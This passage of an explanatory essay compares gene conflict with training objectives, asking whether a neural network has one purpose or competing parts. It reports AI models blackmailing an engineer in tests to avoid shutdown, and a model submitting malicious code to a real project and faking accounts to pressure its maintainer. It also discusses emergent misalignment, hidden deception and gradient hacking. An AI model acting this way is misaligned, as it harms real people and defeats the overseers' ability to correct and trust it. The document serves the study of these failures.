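Biologists can still decide sensibly whether to treat the organism as one agent for a particular trait, by comparing how well the organism's goal and the genes' separate interests predict that trait. The acceptable error depends on the prediction's purpose. A biologist estimating average birth weight can tolerate a larger error than a doctor trying to explain why one pregnancy went wrong.

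## Whether training on one loss gives a neural network one purpose

Genes in one body can conflict because they reach later generations by different routes, or because they differ in their relatedness to the same kin. The parts of a neural network don't seem to differ in either way. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many simple calculations, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in those calculations. Engineers start with random parameters, then train the network by repeatedly changing them to reduce a single measure of error, called the loss.

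A language model, for example, is a network that assigns a probability to each possible next word in a text. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, averaged over many passages. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. The gradient is a list with one entry for each parameter, showing how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training moves each parameter a small step the other way:

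new θᵢ = θᵢ − ηgᵢ

Here θᵢ is a parameter, gᵢ is its entry in the gradient, and η is a small number that sets the step size.

### One rule for every parameter

The case for unity follows from this rule. If a step is small enough, changing parameter i by −ηgᵢ changes the loss by about −ηgᵢ². The total change in the loss is therefore

ΔL ≈ −η(g₁² + g₂² + g₃² + …)

Squares are never negative, so each parameter's change lowers the loss or leaves it the same. In Price's equation, a driver's biased transmission adds a term that can outweigh the harm to its carriers. Training has no such term because parameters don't leave copies of themselves. The whole network passes from one step to the next, so its parameters resemble the members of a clonal group.

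Gardner and Úbeda's test for conflict, which is whether two genes have different optima, gives the same result. If we applied it to two parts of a network, the best output would be the same for both, because the same loss determines how each part changes.

*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) likens this kind of training, called gradient descent, to natural selection acting on a network's random initial parameters. Both processes strengthen whatever works. But the comparison leaves out reproduction, which lets a driver spread while harming its carriers.

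In practice, each training step uses only a sample of the examples, and a step that is too large can raise the loss. Both can make the network worse, but neither gives any parameter a way to succeed separately from the network.

### What a shared loss leaves open

The loss depends only on the network's outputs for its training examples. Suppose every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass. One component of the network might respond to the animal's shape and another to the grass, and both would lower the loss by making the answer "cow" more likely. If a new photograph showed a cow on a beach, the two components would have opposite effects on that answer. Training made both components favor the correct answer on the examples, but it did not determine what they would do on other photographs.

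A network can also end up with a goal other than minimizing its loss. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) uses the term "mesa-optimizer" for a network that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, not for a "subagent" hidden inside the network. Its example from biology is that evolution produced human brains, but people tend not to care how common their alleles are. A network that steadily pursued the wrong goal would be a serious failure for its designers, but it would still have one purpose.

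Training also does little to correct components that barely affect the loss. Suppose an unhelpful component of strength a adds ½ka² to the loss. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η then multiplies a by 1 − ηk. If η is 0.1 and k is 1, the component falls below 1 per cent of its original strength in 44 steps. If k is one millionth, it still has 99 per cent of its strength after 100,000 steps. Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* similarly says that a component could survive a whole training run in regions where the loss is almost flat, but adds that better training methods reduce the problem.

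The distorters in Scott and West's model can likewise survive if they do little harm. But a weak distorter spreads by gaining extra copies, which a weak component of a network does not do. The component may still matter later if people use the network in situations where the component has a larger effect.

### When examples pull in different directions

Different training examples can also require different changes to the same parameters. Suppose a network has two parameters and is trained to reduce the sum of its losses on two tasks, A and B. The gradient is (1, 0) for task A and (−2, 1) for task B, so the total gradient is (−1, 1). If the learning rate η is 0.01, training changes the parameters by (0.01, −0.01).

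| Change in the two parameters | Loss on task A | Loss on task B | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.01, −0.01), the step training takes | +0.01 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| (−0.01, −0.03), another possible step | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

The network gets worse at task A although the total loss falls. The other step in the table would have improved both tasks, but it has to be more than twice as long to reduce the total by the same amount. Gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the total fastest, regardless of how the gains and losses are divided between the tasks.

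This conflict is between the tasks, not the parameters, which both change to reduce the same total loss. The closest parallel in Gardner and Úbeda's theory is the tension within a gene that benefits males and harms females, which they do not count as a conflict.

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) reports real networks that got worse at one task while their overall loss fell. The networks were from Pythia, a family of language models that researchers can examine at many stages of training. The models had to continue sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once.

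Early in training, the models usually gave John the higher score. At step 2,000, a model with 160 million parameters chose correctly between the two names only 32 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. Yet its loss on ordinary text fell steadily, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Accuracy also dropped below 50 per cent in all nine other training runs that Dahiya and Blondin checked at this size.

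They traced the errors to attention heads, components that use information from earlier words to help predict the next one. At step 2,000, some heads were already copying the repeated name to the output. Another head lowers that name's score in the finished model, but at this stage it gave less than 1 per cent of its attention to the name's second appearance. By step 3,000 it gave 85 per cent. When the researchers put the finished head's parameters into the early model, accuracy rose from 32 to 69 per cent.

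The two-task example offers a plausible explanation, since copying earlier words probably helps predict much ordinary text. But Dahiya and Blondin did not measure the gradients from different kinds of text, and they don't know why copying developed first. The problem was also temporary, since the finished models almost always chose the right name.

### Opposed effects and opposed interests

Even in the finished models, some heads raise a name's score while another lowers it. This doesn't show that the heads have different interests. The biceps bends the arm and the triceps straightens it, but both help a person put a hand in the right place. The reason to suspect a conflict between the mouse genes *Igf2* and *Igf2r* is that different birth weights are best for the maternal and paternal copies, rather than that the genes have opposite effects. Attention heads have no comparable difference,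 because training changes them all to reduce the same loss.

An attention head that looks harmful on one task can be useful overall. Other researchers had found that some heads consistently lowered the score of the right answer on certain narrow tasks. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied how one such head in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, behaved on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the network may predict "love" because the word has just appeared. The head lowers the score of such repeated words, which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour accounted for about 77 per cent of the head's effect and reduced the model's overall loss.

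They also disabled three heads that copy the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. The heads that suppress copying then had less to suppress, so they lowered the right name's score less than before. The network partly recovered, and this change accounted for 39 per cent of the recovery. A head with a fixed bias against the right answer would not have adjusted this way.

Later work gives more reasons not to treat such heads as rival factions. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) argues that certain heads suppress copying from the prompt in general, even when the statement being copied is true. Some researchers had thought these heads favoured facts over false statements in the prompt. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) examined how a negation in the prompt changes the answers of Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google. In one example, the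 answer changed from "Red" to "Blue". One head lowered the score of "Red" but raised the scores of words related to black instead of "Blue". A head can therefore lower the score of one answer without raising the score of the answer that replaces it.

### Memorizing and generalizing

Researchers have also described parts of a network as competing during training. In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that networks trained on arithmetic could answer all their training examples correctly long before they could answer new ones, a delay called grokking. One early explanation was that the network first memorizes the examples using one circuit, a group of components that carries out a computation, and that another circuit, which works out the answers, gradually replaces it. Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks large parameters, would favour whichever circuit could produce the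 right answers with smaller parameters.

If this is right, the circuits compete, but they don't have different purposes. The memorizing circuit grows because it lowers the loss, and it shrinks once another circuit lowers the loss more efficiently. In the same way, an allele for sharper eyes can replace one for weaker eyes without conflict within the genome.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, treat grokking as a race between memorizing and generalizing. They trained small networks on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and measured how long each size of network took to learn to answer new problems and how long it took to memorize an equivalent amount of random data. Larger networks memorized faster. By their formula, memorizing takes about 37 passes through the data if the data would fill a tenth of the network's capacity,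 and about 1,000 if it would fill four tenths. Consistent grokking began at roughly the size where memorizing became faster than generalizing.

But Song and Ye timed the two processes in separate training runs, so their results don't show that two circuits oppose each other within one network. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) questions the two-circuit account. It reports that networks follow the same reasoning paths whether or not they have grokked, and that grokking only brings memorized facts into existing circuits.

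The loss alone also doesn't determine how a network organizes its work. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares rules for dividing credit, the signal that determines how each neuron's parameters change. Networks trained on the same kind of addition all learned the same method, but some concentrated it in a few neurons and others spread it over nearly the whole network. The size of the circuit depended much more on the rule than on the random starting point. This makes it harder to infer a particular internal structure from a shared loss, but it isn't evidence of conflict, since the circuits do the same job.

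### What inconsistent errors show about goals

Researchers can also look for a divided purpose in the way a network fails. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually gave language models each question at least 30 times and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the squared error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has a squared error of 9, but all of it comes from variance, so its error-incoherence is 1.

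Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned, the less consistent their errors were. On the science questions, this held even among attempts at the same question, although longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones. Model size had a less clear effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the data for the hardest questions were noisier.

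The paper concludes that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. A blog post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that a model could have very high error-incoherence while making hardly any errors. A broken model that always gave the same answer would count as extremely coherent. One of the researchers replied, agreeing that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and note that their method reveals little about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

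The measure also can't distinguish one purpose from several. The crows that chose between full and empty walnuts made inconsistent mistakes, but that doesn't suggest that parts of a crow have different goals. And the fetus in Kennedy and Higginson's model behaves consistently even though its genes conflict.

Inconsistency also doesn't rule out a steady goal. Suppose a model always avoids the right answer to a question with four options and picks one of the three wrong answers at random. If we score the chosen option as 1 and the others as 0, the model's squared error is always 2, of which 4/3 comes from bias and 2/3 from variance. A third of the error counts as incoherent, even though the model avoids the right answer every time. High variance is better evidence against the narrower claim that a model keeps steering towards one particular wrong outcome.

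### Comparisons with organisms

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, uses intragenomic conflict as an example of how a system's parts can undermine its larger purpose. He quotes Okasha's statement that "intraorganismic conflict is relatively common among modern organisms". He worries that an AI agent might delegate parts of its task to other AI agents, which might then try to preserve themselves or gain influence at the expense of the task.

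This comparison suits a group of AI agents better than the parts of a single network. People can copy, replace or retrain agents separately, so one kind of agent, unlike a parameter, could spread even if it made the group worse at its task. Okasha also argues that organisms usually keep internal conflict small, so his account is equally a reason to ask what could limit conflict in a group of AI agents, as fair meiosis does among genes.

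In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use "subsystem alignment" for the problem of making sure that an agent's parts don't work against each other. One source of conflict is that an agent has to divide its task into subgoals. An agent that builds houses might create a part that cares only about stairs and favours more of them than a good house needs. Giving every part the whole goal would avoid this, but then dividing the task wouldn't make it any simpler.

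Conflict can also arise when an agent searches a vast range of possible solutions and finds one that is itself an optimizer with a slightly different objective. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a system for making pizza that produces an optimizer whose objective is to knead dough. Such an optimizer might behave well during training only so that training would keep it, and then act differently afterwards.

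Demski and Garrabrant present these as conceptual puzzles, not findings about existing networks, and concede that one of their examples, an agent whose parts each have their own goals, is "not particularly realistic". Their argument is most relevant to systems that start separate searches or create separate agents. In a single network, training on one loss would tend to weaken a part whose goal led to too many stairs, if the extra stairs raised the loss during training.

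*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to treating AI as pursuing one overriding goal. It argues that humans, like other evolved agents, have no single scale on which they rank every outcome, and that truly intelligent AI would need similar flexibility. This may be true, but an agent can have many goals without having parts with opposed interests. A person, for example, can want both food and sleep without any conflict among their genes.

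### Whether a component could steer its own training

A component would be more like a selfish gene if it could influence training to preserve or strengthen itself. AI researchers call this gradient hacking, although they usually mean a whole model influencing its own training. The post *Gradient hacking* calls it a "hypothesized phenomenon".

In the simplest proposal, a model checks whether training has changed its objective and performs very badly if it has, so that any change to the objective raises the loss. *Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work* argues that gradient descent defeats this strategy, and reports that Evan Hubinger, who proposed it, no longer endorses the example.

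Suppose a component protects the network's objective by worsening the output when training moves that objective. If the objective has moved a distance d, the component adds sd² to the loss, where s is the strength of its response. The gradient for s is d², which is positive whenever the objective has moved at all, so the next training step makes s smaller. Training therefore weakens the protection each time the protection has any effect, though this may happen slowly, because a strong response also keeps d small.

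The evidence on gradient hacking so far consists mostly of arguments like this one. A February 2026 post asks in its title whether the language model Claude 3 Opus aligned itself by gradient hacking. Even if it did, the whole model would have affected its training, which would not show that one part had gained at the expense of the rest.

To find a selfish component, researchers could look for one that training preserves or strengthens even though weakening it slightly would lower the training loss. Showing that removing the component entirely lowers the loss would not be enough, because gradient descent moves in small steps and can leave such a component in place if weakening it slightly would raise the loss.

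## Conflicting training objectives and competing personas in AI models

A single training objective can combine conflicting aims. A company may want a language model to answer questions fully and also to withhold dangerous information, but for some questions no answer does both. Companies often handle this with reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a scoring system gives each one a number called the reward, and training changes the model's parameters to raise the average reward. Engineers can score every answer on both aims and add the scores. The model then looks a little like a fetus whose maternal and paternal gene copies favour taking different shares of the mother's resources.

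### How far the comparison with a fetus goes

| | Fetus with imprinted genes | Model trained on two rewards added together |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of selection | The success of maternal copies and of paternal copies | The two rewards |
| Disagreement | Each set of copies does best at a different share | Each reward is highest for a different answer |
| Outcome | A share between the two optima | An answer between the two optima |
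| Mark of origin | Chemical marks show which parent a copy came from | No parameter has a mark showing which reward shaped it |
| What changes each part | Selection on maternal and paternal effects separately | One update that raises the total reward |
| Cost | A worse outcome for each side, plus effort spent on the contest | A lower score on each reward |

The comparison holds for the first three rows and fails for the rest. The marks let selection adjust a gene's maternal and paternal effects separately, but a parameter has only one value, and each update changes it according to both rewards at once.

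A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose a model has to choose a share y between 0 and 1. One reward is highest at 1 and the other at 2/3, which are the paternal and maternal optima in Kennedy and Higginson's model of the fetus:

R₁ = −(1 − y)²

R₂ = −(y − ⅔)²

The slope of the two rewards' sum is 2(1 − y) − 2(y − ⅔), so the sum peaks at y = 5/6. Each reward is then 1/36, or about 0.028, below its maximum. If the engineers counted the second reward twice, the best share would fall to 7/9.

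Now suppose the network has two parts that push the share in opposite directions with efforts p and m, so that y = 5/6 + (p − m)/6. As in the fetus, effort is harmful, here lowering both rewards by 0.1 × ((p + m)/2)². If both efforts start at 1, they cancel out, leaving the share at 5/6 but reducing both rewards. Training on the sum of the rewards shrinks both efforts together to zero.

The result changes if the engineers adjust p using only the first reward and m using only the second. The efforts then settle at about 0.56 each. The share is still 5/6, but the contest lowers each reward by a further 0.031. The rewards conflict equally in both cases, so the wasted effort comes from adjusting different parts with different rewards rather than from the conflict alone.

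Engineers sometimes set up such a contest on purpose. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces fake images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each has its own loss. We can naturally describe them as two agents with opposed goals, but they are also separate networks.

### Training in stages

Companies train a language model in stages with different aims. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Later stages train it to be useful and safe. These stages are called fine-tuning when they adapt a model that already works.

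Successive training stages are no closer to the case of the fetus, even though each has its own objective, because an objective that is no longer in use can't respond to the current one. If the model in the example trained on the first reward alone, its share would reach 1. If it then trained on the second reward, and each step closed a tenth of the remaining distance to the share that reward favors, the share would fall to about 0.83 after seven steps and 0.67 after 40. The share may pass through a compromise, but it doesn't settle there. Engineers often add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. This produces a lasting compromise, but the penalty is one more term in the same sum.

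A later training stage can also divide a model by changing its behaviour only in the situations that stage covers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Most of their safety training had consisted of conversations, but the tests let them send emails and use other tools. Kutasov and colleagues think the models fell back on expectations from pretraining, some of them drawn from science fiction about dangerous AI. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

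If this is right, the two training stages produced different behaviour in different situations. This is a kind of disunity, but it is more like incomplete retraining than a conflict between maternal and paternal genes.

### Rewarding an answer and a confession separately

In 2025, OpenAI tested a training method that rewards a model's outputs separately. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered, the researchers asked it for a "confession", a report on whether it had followed its instructions in the answer. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, and its score did not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that had cheated on a task did not lose reward by admitting it.

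The researchers tested the model in situations designed to provoke failures such as invented facts, cheating and deliberate deception. On average across these tests, the model broke its instructions and then failed to admit it in 4.4 per cent of cases. Training made the confessions modestly more honest.

This arrangement is closer to separate selection, because one output can be rewarded for hiding a fault while another is rewarded for revealing it. However, the same parameters produce both outputs and are changed by both rewards, and the rewards don't conflict over any single output. An employee who gets one bonus for sales and another for honest accounts has two incentives but is still one person. The comparison with the fetus would be closer if the answer and the confession came from different parameters and each set could influence the other's output.

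### When a model's principles conflict

Some companies describe how a model should behave in a document called a specification. The principles in it can conflict, and Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such conflicts systematically. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve its costs.

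Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. Over 70,000 of the more than 300,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement among the models.

The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification. All five failed the check in 9.7 per cent of the scenarios where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7 per cent of those where they largely agreed. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of faults in the specification, since five quite different answers should include an acceptable one if any exists. The three models that judged compliance agreed only about 70 per cent of the time, partly because they interpreted the principles differently.

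These results show that a specification can leave conflicts unresolved, but they don't show that any single model is divided. If six models always scored 6 on a value and six always scored 2, the models would disagree widely even though each was perfectly consistent. To find division within one model, researchers would have to give it the same conflict many times, in different words and settings, and see whether it kept favouring the same value.

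### Characters a model can take on

A persona is a consistent character, with its own apparent aims and manner, that a language model can take on. Training on text produces personas because a model that has to predict the words of nurses, swindlers and comic villains can reduce its loss by representing how such people talk and what they want. Representing the nurse lowers the same loss as representing the villain, even though their aims are opposed.

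Some evidence on personas comes from an unexpected result of fine-tuning. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant gave users code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave malicious or alarming answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The original model gave no such answers. The wider change didn't appear when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a security class, so the flawed code alone does not explain it.

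Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In an interview summarized by Qureshi, Owain Evans, who worked on the experiment, says the leading explanation is that fine-tuning sometimes changes which character the model plays. Someone who secretly gives people dangerous code is probably malicious in other ways too, but supplying it for a class doesn't suggest malice.

Later in 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI linked the effect to internal features, which are patterns of activity in the network that tend to appear with a particular kind of content. One feature was most active on text from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model give malicious answers, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples also restored normal behaviour.

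Runjin Chen and colleagues developed a more general method in the same year. They recorded a network's activity while it answered under instructions to show a trait, such as flattery, and again under instructions to avoid it. They call the difference between the two averages a persona vector. When they fine-tuned two small open models on various datasets, the further a model's activity shifted along a vector, the more of the trait it tended to show afterwards, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97.

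Researchers could also reduce an unwanted trait by adding its vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. Because the vector already supplied the trait during training, the parameters did not have to change as much to produce it.

These experiments support the idea that a model's whole character can shift at once, because changing one feature affects answers on many subjects. But a persona vector works more like a dial than a separate agent, because a model can be slightly more flattering without containing a flatterer that competes with the rest of the network. Fine-tuning also strengthened the malicious persona through ordinary training on one loss, because that persona fitted the new training examples.

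### A theory of agents within a network

A more ambitious account describes a network as a combination of smaller agents. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent an agent by the probabilities it assigns to possible outcomes, such as the next word. They combine agents by logarithmic pooling:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … / Z

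Here o is an outcome, each β is one agent's weight, the weights add up to 1, and Z makes the combined probabilities add up to 1. Lee and colleagues count an agent as better off in the combination if outcomes it gave high probability become more likely. The agent's score is the average logarithm of its own probabilities, the same kind of quantity that training a language model improves.

Suppose the outcomes are a useful answer, a joke and a lecture. One agent gives them probabilities of 79, 20 and 1 per cent, and the other gives 79, 1 and 20. Combining the two with equal weights gives about 90, 5 and 5. Each agent's score rises from −0.55 to −0.53, because the combination shifts probability from the outcomes only one agent favours to the one both favour.

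Lee and colleagues prove that two different agents can't both gain in this way when there are only two outcomes. The combined probability of "yes" always lies between the two agents' own probabilities. The agent with the higher probability gains from a lower one only if its own is below half, and the agent with the lower probability gains from a higher one only if its own is above half, so they can't both gain.

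Another of their results limits what the theory can show about a real network. Any set of probabilities, if none is zero, can be split into any number of different agents. A fair coin, for example, is the equal combination of an agent that assigns heads a probability of 80 per cent and one that assigns it 20 per cent, but nobody would conclude from this that the coin contains two opposed agents. Such a split is therefore not evidence of conflict, and Lee and colleagues say that the agents in their theory need not correspond to any circuit or persona in a trained model.

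The theory also assumes that an agent favours what it predicts. This is questionable for a language model, which may predict a murder in a crime story without being disposed to cause one.

Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. Some users have reported that training a language model to be helpful makes it easier to draw out a hostile character. According to the theory, if a benevolent persona gains weight while the model's overall behaviour stays nearly the same, something else must offset the increase. For example, if the benevolent persona moves the output by three units and the total may move by only one, another change must move it back by two. That change could be a stronger hostile persona or less weight on other benevolent ones.

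The balance between personas resembles the escalation between growth-promoting and growth-restraining genes, but has a different cause. The genes escalate because selection acts on each side separately. The theory predicts a balance between personas because it assumes that their combined behaviour can barely change. That assumption may often fail, since companies train for safety in order to change behaviour.

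Lee and colleagues also prove that, for the same small overall change, bringing out the hostile persona and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening the benevolent one alone. Chen and colleagues succeeded with a similar approach, adding an unwanted trait during training, but they weren't testing this theorem.

### How far training one character carries over

If a model has one unified character, improving its conduct in one setting should improve it in others. Kutasov and colleagues tested this mainly on Claude Sonnet 4, which initially took the harmful option in 22 per cent of their test cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in very similar situations lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the AI explaining its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

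In another set of examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, so the model itself had nothing to gain by misbehaving. Training on three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these examples reduced misbehaviour as much as training on 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test. It also led to better results on a broader audit of the model's conduct.

In other experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs behaving well, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement lasted when models trained on such documents later went through reinforcement learning.

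So training can change something general enough to affect both advice and action. Yet after the training on documents, models described Claude's beliefs differently from their own when asked about each. The difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. Kutasov and colleagues interpret this difference as incomplete attachment to the Claude persona. It needn't mean two characters are competing, since a new employee can also describe a company's values accurately before coming to hold them.

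*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, is less encouraging. It reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, because Kutasov and colleagues were reporting the methods that had carried over best, and their own training on near-copies of the test carried over badly. Together, the two accounts suggest that a model's character is partly unified, and that how unified it is depends on the training.

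### A model that attacked although it called the attack harmful

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has documented a sharper inconsistency. In July 2026, it tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The model had access to the real internet, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

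Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this case with simulated tools, so nothing could reach the internet. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to that summary, indicating, for example, that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the attack.

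With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking would be harmful and outside the task. But with 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, and this fell to three of 25 when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked despite saying, when asked, that this would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear in three models.

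Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. One could describe the model more dramatically as having two personas, a careful one that answers questions and a reckless one that carries out tasks.

Other findings fit a single aim better. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument that the models gave about whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. If the models had only been confused, some of their errors should have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers call the pattern "motivated reasoning"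 and think it probably comes from a tendency to complete assigned tasks, though they had little direct evidence about the training.

They also questioned Mythos 5 after each step of the runs with 16 clarifications. As the task went on, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. If a careful persona answered the questions and a reckless one did the work, and neither influenced the other, there would be no reason for the answers to drift this way.

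In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 1 per cent or less for three later Claude models. But the later models were much more likely to recognize that they were in an alignment test, so they could behave worse outside such tests.

### One agent, several agents or none

Treating a model as one agent makes sense if a goal inferred from its behaviour in some situations predicts what it does in others. Researchers could infer the goal from half of a varied set of tasks and use it to predict the model's responses to the other half. For comparison, they could predict each of those responses from the most similar case in the first half. If the goal predicted them no better, there would be little reason to call the model an agent, even if some of its answers sounded purposeful.

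Describing a model as several personas would be useful if each predicted a different set of behaviours and researchers could change one set without much affecting the others. A feature identified as a persona should also control more than the behaviour researchers used to find it. Strengthening a malicious persona, for example, should make the model act maliciously in ways they had not yet examined. The experiments on emergent misalignment come fairly close to meeting this standard. Even then, the personas would be alternative characters that one network can produce, and they would not need to have separate interests.

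Evidence of separate interests would have to look more like the contest in the fetus. In the earlier example, weakening both opposed parts of the network leaves the share at 5/6 and raises both rewards by 0.031. If researchers found two such parts in a real network, they could weaken both and then resume the original training. Parts left over from incomplete training would stay weak, but if each part had its own reward, their efforts would grow back to about 0.56, even though this would lower both rewards.

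Treating Mythos 5 as a single agent with a strong tendency to finish its task explains the attacks, the one-sided arguments and the drifting answers. It explains less well why an explicit instruction stopped most of the attacks, unless the agent also gives weight to direct orders. A useful next experiment would add to the model's working summary its own statement that the attack is harmful and outside the task. If the model then stopped, the problem would probably be that it doesn't make that judgement while working. If it attacked anyway, the problem would be that the judgement has too little effect on what it does.
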